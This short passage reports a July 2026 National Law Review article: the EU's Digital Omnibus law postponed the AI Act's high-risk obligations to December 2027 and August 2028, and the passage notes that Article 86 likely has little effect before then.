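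According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.
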